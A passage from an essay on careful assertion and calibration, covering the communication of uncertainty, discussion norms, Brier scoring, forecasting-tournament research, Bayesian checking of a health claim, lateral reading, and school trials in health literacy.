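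The range had an advantage over the sentence because it showed people how wrong the figure might be. But when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people did not find the figure clearly more or less uncertain. Writing "an estimated 116,000" instead of "116,000" didn't make people see any uncertainty, so "estimated" is a poor way to warn them of it.

Readers should also trust an uncertain figure slightly less, since they ought to rely on it less. Losing trust in an honest source would be worse, but the ranges barely caused that. These were official statistics, though, so the finding may not apply to Priya, whose claims aren't backed by a statistics office. People also react to ranges differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, cites work in which 25–49% of people took them as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% as a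 sign of the opposite.

### Having to explain one's reasoning

Giving reasons for a claim might also make the speaker think harder. Psychologists have studied something similar called process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a judgement. They distinguish this from outcome accountability, in which people answer only for whether the judgement proved right.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their outcomes, their process, a mixture of both, or neither. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events over ten months. Those held accountable in any way did better than those who were not. Accountability for outcomes improved accuracy more than accountability for process, and the gap grew with time. But forecasters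 who had to justify their process shared their knowledge more usefully, and people who read what they wrote became more accurate.

Other experiments have had mixed results on the speaker's own accuracy. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) state their finding in their title: *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability worked better than outcome accountability on simple tasks but not on complex ones.

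*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference between holding people accountable for their outcomes and for their process. Process accountability worked better on simple tasks and outcome accountability on complex ones. The analysis is shaky, because results varied enormously and its table gives identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error. Chang's experiment is larger and closer to ordinary argument about the news. It suggests that people should give the grounds for their claims mainly for their listeners' sake, and that speakers who want to become more accurate should also find out how often they were right.

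### Hedges, spare digits and silence

Priya could have made her first sentence safer by writing, "The bus lane may be having some impact on certain businesses." This sounds more careful than "killing the high street", but no set of accounts could show it was wrong. The 50% claim about Mill Road expresses more doubt, but it still includes something that the traders' figures could contradict. Sabien allows vague claims but asks people to say openly when they have only a hunch, so that nobody mistakes it for an argument.

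The opposite fault is false precision. If Priya wrote that she was 52.7% sure, readers might think she had calculated it. Friedman's forecasters could choose any whole percentage, yet about three-quarters of their answers were multiples of five. Among untrained people working alone, rounding forecasts to seven equal categories increased the error on the typical question by only 0.2%, too little to distinguish from chance. When most people say 53% instead of 50%, the difference probably means nothing.

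Rounding also has drawbacks. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, points out that a listener who hears "10%" can't tell whether the speaker means exactly that or something nearby. Rounding errors also build up when someone multiplies several estimates together. Lewis prefers to give the precise number and say separately how resilient it is, meaning how much it would probably change with more evidence or thought. Priya might say, "50%, but an hour with the traders' accounts could take me to 10% or 90%." An economist who had already studied the accounts might also say 50% and expect to stay there. Muehlhauser quotes a similar Open Philanthropy forecast, which gave transformative AI within twenty years a chance of at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness".

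Some people respond to all this by saying nothing. Sabien reports that people often complain they will never say anything if discussion takes so much effort, and he answers, "correct, thank you". He would rather lose some contributions than let standards slip. But this may silence the wrong people, since someone who worries about being wrong will follow the advice, while someone who has never worried about it will carry on posting. A silent person's evidence is also lost to the group, as the later diners' tips were in the restaurant cascade. Sabien's other guidelines offer a better solution by letting people retract and redraft what they said, and present an incomplete thought as long as they call it incomplete. Priya could write, "Three shops have closed since March. Could it be the bus lane?"

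### Whose rules are these?

Sabien spent over a year trying to work out good norms from first principles, then abandoned the drafts. He listed thirteen people he considered unusually good at discussion, including Galef, Salamon, Yudkowsky and Habryka, and wrote down what they seemed to do more often than others. So the guidelines describe a style he admires. The style may well help them think clearly, but he didn't look for people who write this way and reason badly, or who ignore the guidelines and reason well.

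He nevertheless meant the list to be "fairly straightforward and uncontroversial", and put the burden of proof on anyone who broke a guideline. Readers could therefore complain that he had turned one person's list into everyone's rules. Bensinger liked the list, but it differed from his own idea of the basics. He wrote a second one in February 2023, and correctly predicted that it wouldn't match other people's ideas either. One reviewer objected to his advice against treating arguments like soldiers, or weapons for one's own side, on the grounds that having two people each argue one side can be a healthy way to find the truth.

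Zack Davis (2023) rejected the idea of such a list in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*, comparing it to a set of guidelines for "physicist motors". Electric motors and jet engines both obey the laws of physics, in different ways, so there is no special kind of motor that belongs to physicists. Similarly, any discussion that reaches the truth does so because it follows the laws of probability, and different kinds of discussion can do this. In a courtroom, for example, each side looks only for arguments that help its own case, and the jury hears both. For Davis, the real basics are the principles that explain why a guideline works, such as that an argument can improve your conclusion only if it could have changed it.

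Davis tests a guideline by asking how breaking it would lead people to a wrong answer. For example, if nobody considers alternative explanations, the group will be wrong whenever one of those explanations is true. Bensinger also recommends goodwill, including forgiveness over punishment, but Davis can't see how a harsher group would get more answers wrong. He worries that a friendly group might, if its members let errors pass that an opponent would have challenged. He also says he tends to agree with whoever he is talking to, so people who rewarded him for changing his mind would make his reasoning worse.

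A commenter replied that "physicist motors" did once exist. People built windmills and water wheels by intuition until engineers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries applied mathematics to them. Those engineers won the argument because anyone could measure how well a motor ran, but the quality of a discussion is much harder to measure.

The five steps do well on Davis's test. If Priya reports her inference as an observation, for example, her neighbours will count it as evidence and become too sure that the bus lane is to blame. Goodwill may also pass the test, if harsh replies frighten people into silence and the group loses what they knew. Experiments could show whether a group loses more that way than it gains from having its errors caught. One reader of Davis's post asked whether anyone had measured progress in discussion at all, and said they had never seen it done.

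## Matching confidence to accuracy through scored practice

Priya gave a 50% chance that takings on the high street had fallen at least five points further than on Mill Road. Nobody can judge from one result whether 50% was sensible, because she allowed for both outcomes, but a long run of her claims would be better evidence. If about half of the claims she gives a 50% chance prove true, and about eight in ten of those she gives an 80% chance, her neighbours can use her numbers without adjusting them. Calibration is this match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true.

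People practise it with a simple exercise:

1. Answer a list of questions, and give the probability that each answer is right.
2. Look up the correct answers.
3. Group your answers by the confidence you stated, so that all the 80% answers are together.
4. Compare each group's stated confidence with the share you got right.
5. Adjust, and repeat with new questions.

According to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post from Open Philanthropy, a person can answer hundreds of questions in a few hours. If they find that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, they can start saying 65% whenever they have that feeling.

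### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorology journal in 1950, sums up a list of probabilities in one number. For yes-or-no claims, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst.

Suppose Dana states ten claims at 90%, and seven prove true:

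At 90%: (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) ÷ 10 = 0.25
At 70%: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) ÷ 10 = 0.21

She would have done better to say 70%. She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so her overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of knowing that most of the claims were true. Nearly all of her penalty came from the three false ones.

The score also rewards honesty. If Dana believes that a claim has probability p but states q, the score she should expect is

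p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her answer does not affect p(1 − p). The other term is zero if she states what she believes and positive otherwise, so honesty minimises her expected penalty. This would not hold if the penalty were just the gap between her number and the result, without the squaring. If she were 70% sure, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% but 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty.

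Ten claims are too few to show that Dana is overconfident. Someone whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time will get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time, if the claims are unrelated.

### Calibrated but ignorant

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) repeats an example about a doctor who gives every unborn baby a 50% chance of being a boy. About half of the babies are boys, so the doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, but parents learn nothing from the forecast.

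The missing skill is resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score includes both skills:

Brier score = calibration error + variability − resolution

Variability depends only on what share of the claims are true. For Dana's ten claims it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Her calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and her resolution is zero because she gave every claim the same number. Saying 70% for every claim would have removed the calibration error, but to score below 0.21 she would have to know something about which claims are true. If she had given 100% to five claims, all true, and 40% to the other five, of which two were true, she would also have been perfectly calibrated, but her score would have been 0.12.

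### What practice improves, and on which questions

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained 24 people in two experiments. In one, people answered 200 questions per session for eleven sessions and got detailed feedback on their results after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The other experiment had three sessions and showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others.

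Between three months and a year later, 16 of the 24 trained people took another test, with 500 questions such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) compared 15 of them with 12 untrained people and eight experts on calibration, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. The untrained people's average confidence was 5.7 points too high, while the trained people's was 2.9 points too low and the experts' 6.8 points too low. The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, and had apparently overcorrected.

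Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that this apparently good retention was luck. The new test happened to be about as difficult as the questions people had trained on, so the level of confidence they had learnt may have suited it. Trained people were no better than untrained ones at noticing which questions were hard. When they moved from hard questions to easy ones, their confidence rose by only about three points for every ten-point rise in accuracy.

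Stone and Opel tested whether feedback on confidence also improves knowledge. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, some students spent a few minutes going over a graph of their own calibration with a researcher, others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. All then judged another 100 slides. The table gives the results for the harder half.

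| Hard slides | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Share right before | Share right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 18.8 points | 10.6 points | 56% | 58% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 points | 18.4 points | 57% | 71% |
| Neither | 18.8 points | 16.8 points | 58% | 60% |

Students apparently have to practise judging their confidence separately from learning the subject. Feedback made them less overconfident but taught them little about art. The lecture taught them about art, but their overconfidence stayed the same on the hard slides and rose from 4 to 11 points on the easy ones.

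Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked whether practice on general knowledge questions would help people in their own profession. They had 54 current and recent petroleum students give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Before training, the trained group's ranges contained it only 42% of the time. After written feedback on their own results, the figure rose to 59% on new general knowledge questions, so their ranges were still much too narrow. On petroleum engineering questions it was 50%, about the same as in a control group that had received no feedback. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback into the control group.

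An online course from the company Hubbard Decision Research takes three to four hours and adds two techniques to the feedback. In the first, an imaginary bet, you choose between winning $1,000 if your answer is right and winning it on a wheel that pays out with a probability equal to your stated confidence. You lower your confidence if you prefer the wheel and raise it if you prefer to bet on your answer, until you have no preference. The second is a premortem, in which you assume your answer is wrong and try to explain why.

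Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after this course, without a control group. The analysts answered true-or-false questions about city populations and gave ranges they were 90% sure of. Averaged over the two tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to one, but the final average was near zero because it combined opposite errors. The analysts still gave ranges that were too narrow, and on the true-or-false questions they were underconfident before the course and more so after it.

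Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had taught analysts to be less confident, rather than to recognise more accurately when they were right. If so, the course could do harm at work. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts in which the analysts were already underconfident.

A few hours of practice can correct a consistent error on one kind of question, but people will probably need new feedback when the questions change. In *Takeaways from calibration training*, one practitioner reports feeling less well calibrated when switching between everyday events and questions about effective altruism.

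### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting world events is a harder test, because nobody can look up the answers yet. In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament among five university teams. Each team had to submit daily probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. After two years, the Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. Its volunteers made the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues later rounded.

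*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's experiments. The organisers recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a university degree. Most were American men, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. The organisers paid volunteers for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

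In the first year, the organisers randomly assigned people to training in probability, training in scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, join an online team, or trade in a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts.

The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions. Probability training covered five topics:

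- Look at how often similar events have happened.
- Extend past trends, with caution.
- Average several estimates, such as polls and expert opinions.
- Use mathematical models where they exist.
- Watch for predictable biases, including overconfidence.

One forecasting question in 2011 was whether a lethal clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, because such clashes had happened in roughly a fifth of four-month periods, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone. Starting from the usual frequency was still sensible, and a method can only be judged over many questions.

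*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for people who worked alone in all four years. The organisers combined the two kinds of training from the second year, and in the third they added advice on politics, such as considering who holds power and what they want. The paper's Brier scores run from 0 to 2 because they add the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

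| Year and training | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, with politics added | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, with politics added | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gaps correspond to effect sizes of about 0.5 in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the last two. This is impressive for less than an hour of teaching, especially as people still showed the effect months later on questions they had never seen. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that, over three years, untrained people working alone correctly picked the most likely outcome 60.7% of the time and trained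 people 61.5%, so a 10% improvement does not mean that people were right 10% more often. Training did more to correct their confidence, reducing their overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0.

Mellers and colleagues found that the course improved resolution as well as calibration in both years they studied, so it did more than make people cautious. This fits Stone and Opel's result, because the course taught people how to find better answers and also warned them about overconfidence.

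Chang and colleagues' yearly figures leave out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, and trained people tended to answer fewer questions in the first year. If the excluded trained people were poor forecasters, leaving them out made the training look better. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit in an analysis that covered almost everyone who gave probabilities that year.

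Many people returned and stayed in the same group, so the four years are also not separate replications. New recruits provide a more independent test. Trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, but each difference was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

Nobody knows which part of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar events scored best, but people may have used comparisons mainly on questions where good ones were available. Forecasts marked as using reviews of past mistakes scored worst, probably because people write such reviews after a bad forecast.

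### Training, practice, teams and talent

The project's victory is a poor measure of what the course achieved, because *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the victory to training, motivated teams and prediction markets, the selection of the best forecasters, and better ways of combining forecasts. Mellers and colleagues give second-year figures that help to separate these factors. The table shows average scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open.

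| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.39 |
| Trained, alone | 0.36 |
| Untrained, in a team | 0.32 |
| Trained, in a team | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

Joining a team helped about twice as much as training. But the organisers also taught team members to demand good evidence, explain their forecasts and criticise one another constructively. The benefit of a team therefore includes a second kind of training, which resembles careful assertion. People who commented more to their teammates tended to make more accurate forecasts.

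Superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, whom the organisers placed together in five elite teams. If they had just been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that top performers avoided this decline two years in a row.

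It is unclear how much of the top performers' lead came from talent, because they also updated their forecasts far more often (7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 on ordinary teams) and had unusually good teammates. To separate these causes, the organisers would have had to leave some top performers, chosen at random, in ordinary teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) links accuracy to several traits and habits, including cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, time spent thinking and frequent updating.

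Evidence about practice is weaker still, because nobody assigned people at random to practise more. Moore and colleagues found that people with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one year. Chang and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, but they may have cared more or followed the news more closely. Training, ability, motivation and updating together explained only 10–20% of the differences in accuracy between people.

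### Where scored practice fails

Priya can score her claim about takings if the traders show her their accounts, but she can't score her belief that the bus lane is to blame, because nobody can repeat the same spring without the lane. IARPA chose questions that would have a clear answer, generally within a year. Questions about motives, history or the effects of a policy often never get a clear answer. People who argue about them may have to rely on calibration practised on other questions, and the experiments give little reason to expect much of it to carry over.

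Even when people get an answer, it may come too late to learn from. Weather forecasters, who are known for good calibration, can find out the next day whether it rained, whereas the tournament's questions in its first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days. Slow answers matter because measuring calibration takes many claims. Out of 100 unrelated claims made with 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated person will quite often get as few as 76 or as many as 84 right. Someone who records two claims a week at 80% needs about a year to collect 100, and will then have checked only one level of confidence.

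The outcomes of different claims can also depend on one another. Suppose Dana gives each of ten buses a 90% chance of running tomorrow, and her only doubt is a strike that would stop them all. She will get all ten right or none, so her score can't match her 90% confidence, even though that confidence may be reasonable. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who get no feedback on outcomes as they go should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. They concluded that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced". That seems too strong for someone with hundreds of unrelated questions, but their result is a good reason not to conclude much from a record of twenty claims about the same election.

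A person can also improve a score by choosing easy questions. If Dana adds 90 near-certainties to her original ten claims, states them at 99% and gets them all right, her average Brier score falls from 0.25 to about 0.025, even though she has learnt nothing. She can fake good calibration just as easily. If she instead adds 20 near-certainties and labels them all 90%, 27 of her 30 claims at 90% will be true, and she will look perfectly calibrated.

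The Good Judgment Project guarded against this by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. On its leaderboards, a forecaster working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same group, so forecasters had reason to answer only when they expected to beat that score. No one else is forecasting the questions on Dana's private list, but she could ask a colleague to choose them.

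## Checking a claim that someone else has made

Scored practice works because someone can look up the answers. Most claims that people hear come without an answer key, so they have to decide how far to believe a friend, a journalist or a doctor before they know who was right. They can do this in five steps:

1. Decide whether the claim matters enough to check.
2. Trace it to its first source.
3. Find out what people independent of that source say about it.
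4. Ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.
5. Set a degree of belief.

### A £60 course of capsules

Omar gets migraines. A friend sends him a newspaper article about herbal capsules that supposedly halve the number of migraines people have. A course costs £60. Omar knows that most remedies of this kind don't work, so he starts by giving this one a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9.

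Checking takes time, so he first asks whether the answer could change anything he does. If the article had been about how many hearts an octopus has, he could have left it unchecked, as long as he didn't repeat it as fact. But suppose even a modest reduction in migraines would be worth £300 to him. The capsules are worth buying if the chance that they work is above 20%, because 20% of £300 is £60, the price of the capsules. If he puts the chance at 10%, he shouldn't buy them, but decent evidence could raise his estimate above 20%, so it is worth looking for some. He should ask the same question about claims he likes. If he checks only the unwelcome ones, he will make the same mistake as the physicists who looked hardest for errors when their results differed from Millikan's.

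The journalist names a research institute, and on its website Omar finds a report of a trial with 60 people. Those who took the capsules went from eight days of migraine a month to four, which explains the word "halve". But those who took nothing went from eight days to six. People tend to join a migraine trial when their headaches are unusually bad, so many would have improved anyway. The comparison suggests that the capsules prevented two days of migraine a month, not four.

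Next, Omar leaves the institute's website and searches for its name elsewhere. He learns that the institute belongs to a university and doesn't sell capsules. He also finds a comment on the trial by a pharmacist, who points out that everyone in it knew whether they were taking the capsules. Hopeful people may have counted their bad days less strictly.

For the fourth step, he guesses that a trial like this would show a benefit 80% of the time if the capsules work. If they don't, hope and chance might still produce the same result 20% of the time. The report is therefore four times as likely if the claim is true:

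Before: odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Likelihood ratio: 80% ÷ 20% = 4.
After: odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%.

The capsules probably don't work, but a 31% chance is worth a try. Omar's figures are rough, and the one that matters most is the 20% chance that the institute would publish a favourable report on a useless product. If he had discovered that the institute sells the capsules, he might have raised that figure to 40%. The ratio would then be 2 and the odds 2 to 9, or 18%, and he would keep his £60.

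### A second report from the same source

The next day, Omar reads about the capsules in a second newspaper. If the reporter repeated the result of the same trial, Omar has learnt nothing new and stays at 31%. A second independent, equally informative trial would multiply his odds by four again, making them 16 to 9, or 64%.

A repeated report can add a little if he hasn't read the original. If he had seen only the first newspaper, he might have given the trial a ratio of 5, but used 4 because the journalist could have misread it. A second journalist giving the same account makes a misreading less likely. But more reports can only convince him that the trial had the result they describe, so the ratio can't rise above 5, and his odds can't rise above 5 to 9, or 36%.

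### Following the argument or trusting the expert

Omar had to judge for himself how easily a weak trial could mislead people. He could have asked a neurologist instead, and Bayes' rule applies to her opinion as it does to any other evidence. Suppose she hasn't seen this trial but tells him that the capsules don't work. If she would say this about 90% of useless remedies and 30% of useful ones, her opinion divides his odds that they work by three, from 4:9 to 4:27. That is a probability of about 13%, so he no longer buys the capsules.

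In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky considered what happens when one also hears the expert's reasons. In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist far more readily. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

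To explain this, Yudkowsky described a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night makes no difference, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. Similarly, a true claim tends to have good arguments for it, and experts tend to believe it because of those arguments. A person who already knows the arguments therefore learns little from the experts' agreement.

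This holds only for someone who knows all the arguments and can follow them. To someone who can't follow them, Yudkowsky wrote, "they're just impressive noises". He admitted that experts are more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and that their judgement may rest on decades of experience they can't put into words. He would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability slightly more than himself, even if both made the same statement. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes.

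Amateurs often fail to meet these conditions and don't notice. Omar can follow the report of one trial, but if four others found that the capsules did nothing, the neurologist is much more likely to have heard of those trials.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued for more deference in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten ancient history, and thought he was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously right, and then he thought the same of the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped, because they were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky and their theories contradicted one another.

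Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, then his being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true (a likelihood ratio of 1), and he should keep to the historians' view. He called this a form of learned helplessness, but he meant it as a defence. He reserved it for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about, and still trusted his own reasoning in most other matters.

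Yudkowsky and Alexander disagree less than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky assumed that the listener can judge the argument, and Alexander had found that he couldn't. People can test themselves by reading the best case for each of two incompatible theories, as Alexander did by accident. Anyone who finds both convincing should probably ask an expert.

Few amateurs bother with such a test, and being confident doesn't make up for skipping it. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky describes concluding from economics blogs that the Bank of Japan's policies were costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank later changed its policies, and Yudkowsky took the 2.3% growth that followed as confirmation, contrasting it with an earlier trend of falling real GDP. But Japan's real GDP had already grown in both 2010 and 2012, before the change. Some professional economists agreed with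 him about the policy, so he may still have been right, but the growth figures were much weaker evidence than he thought. An economist would have been more likely to notice this.

If everyone defers completely, nobody finds the experts' mistakes. Amateurs can avoid much of the danger of questioning experts by keeping their impressions separate from their beliefs, as Salamon and Rayhawk suggested. An amateur who thinks she has found a flaw in the standard view can publish the argument and ask specialists what is wrong with it, while still acting on the standard view.

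### Leaving the page to judge it

Someone who defers still has to choose whom to believe, and almost anyone can look like an expert online. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. Most of the historians and students stayed on a site to study it closely, and official-looking logos and web addresses often fooled them. The fact checkers glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to find out who ran it and what other people said about them. Using this method, which the paper calls lateral reading, they reached better conclusions in much less time.

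Historians evaluate sources for a living, so their failure probably didn't come from a general lack of critical thinking. They thought hard about material that the website's owners had chosen. Omar would have made the same mistake if he had judged the institute by its own "About us" page.

Lateral reading seems fairly easy to teach. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, trained high school teachers in an American city to give six one-hour lessons over three months, as part of a compulsory course on government. Tested before and after the lessons, the 271 students who took them improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so differences between the teachers or schools may account for some of the gain. The set tasks required students to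 look things up, which is closer to real behaviour than answering multiple-choice questions, but a student who searches well for a teacher may not search at all at home.

Other American studies had similar results. *Lateral reading* (2021), which describes a trial in an online college course, reports that students from middle school to college had improved after earlier in-person lessons. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compares 136 students in a civics course that included such lessons with 94 who took the usual version. By the end, the students who had the lessons were more likely to read laterally on test problems.

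The civics students also rated how often they used lateral reading for school work, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "constantly". The average rose from 3.36 to 3.54 among those who had the lessons and from 3.22 to 3.28 among the rest. The clearest change was in how often they found out who publishes a website, which rose by about half a point with the lessons and a fifth of a point without them. Before the lessons, both groups said they read laterally between "sometimes" and "often". Some may have reported what they thought they should do, which is a good reason to prefer the test problems to the ratings.

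### Health claims in East African schools

Omar also had to know what makes a trial worth believing. A group of researchers, mainly from East Africa and Norway, teaches this to schoolchildren in a project called Informed Health Choices. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (2017) describes their first large trial, in central Uganda. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary schools to give nine 80-minute lessons or to carry on as usual. In the lessons, the children, mostly aged 10 to 12, read a comic-book story and learnt 12 ideas, including that treatments can do harm, that one person's experience is poor evidence, and that a fair comparison needs similar groups of people.

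In 2022, the researchers tried a version for secondary schools in 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 11,344 students. Teachers in half the schools, again chosen at random, gave ten 40-minute lessons on nine ideas. In both age groups, students took a multiple-choice test at the end of term and again a year later. The table shows how many passed. The pass mark was 13 out of 24 in primary schools and 9 out of 18 in secondary schools.

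| | Schools with the lessons | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, end of term | 69% | 27% |
| Primary, one year later | 80% | 51% |
| Secondary, end of term | 58% | 26% |
| Secondary, one year later | 53% | 29% |

These are large differences for seven to twelve hours of teaching, and most of the effect lasted a year. The primary school gap narrowed because children without the lessons partly caught up. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) considered whether those children had learnt from taking the test once or had just grown older, but found no explanation convincing.

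Many pupils also missed the second test. In primary schools, 62% of the children took it where the lessons were taught, and 45% where they were not. Under the assumption about the absent children that shrinks the difference the most, the schools with the lessons would still have scored 6 points higher on average, instead of about 16. In secondary schools, 27% of the students who took the first test missed the second.

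The same researchers wrote the lessons and the test, so a high score may show mainly that students learnt what the test covered. It is harder to tell whether they used what they had learnt. Nsangi and colleagues asked the primary school children if they had thought about the basis of the last health claim they heard. About 54% of those who had the lessons said yes, compared with 49% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

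*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic measure. The researchers asked ten randomly chosen students in each school to write down a health claim they had met in the past week, say what it was based on, and judge whether it was reliable. Only 23% of students who had the lessons did all of this correctly, compared with about 12% in the other schools. So the lessons apparently helped some students to judge real claims outside the classroom.

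The lessons may not have changed what students did after judging a claim. Chesire and colleagues asked students why they would or wouldn't follow the health advice in the claim, and found no clear difference between students who had the lessons and those who didn't. Among students who got as far as judging the claim and gave a usable answer to this question, 84% of those with the lessons and 90% of those without gave personal experience as a reason. Yet teachers had spent part of the course explaining that personal experience isn't enough. The researchers did not observe any actual health choices.

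The lessons may also have done some harm. Half of the teachers who gave them said they had at least sometimes seen students rely on the unreliable claims used as examples. Gilbert's distracted students similarly misremembered false statements as true. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many students would have believed the example claims anyway, but teachers could remind students more often which examples are false. Most of these teachers also said that students had begun to challenge them, though only 10% found this unpleasant.

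One of the 12 ideas taught in the Ugandan primary schools was that an expert's opinion alone is not a reliable basis for a claim about a treatment. A year later, 68% of the children who had the lessons answered both questions on this correctly, compared with 43% of the others. Children who took the idea too far would become the amateurs Alexander worried about. But its literal meaning is only that they should ask what the expert's opinion is based on, which Yudkowsky recommended to people who can understand the answer.

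### A classroom trial in Bihar

A student who learns to doubt health claims might be no better at judging political ones. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Bihar, India's poorest state. The researchers recruited about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages and randomly assigned half the villages to four 90-minute classes on misinformation, taught with health examples over 14 weeks. Students in the other villages took classes in conversational English, so both groups spent about the same time with a teacher and with one another. A state agency offered both courses in village libraries as official certificate programmes.

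The misinformation classes covered common biases, how to judge a source, and how to talk to relatives who repeat false stories. Teachers taught students to notice emotional language, to avoid trusting a message just because it came from someone of their own ethnic group, and to ask who is a proper authority on the subject, which for a health question might be the local community health worker. They did not recommend particular newspapers or television channels.

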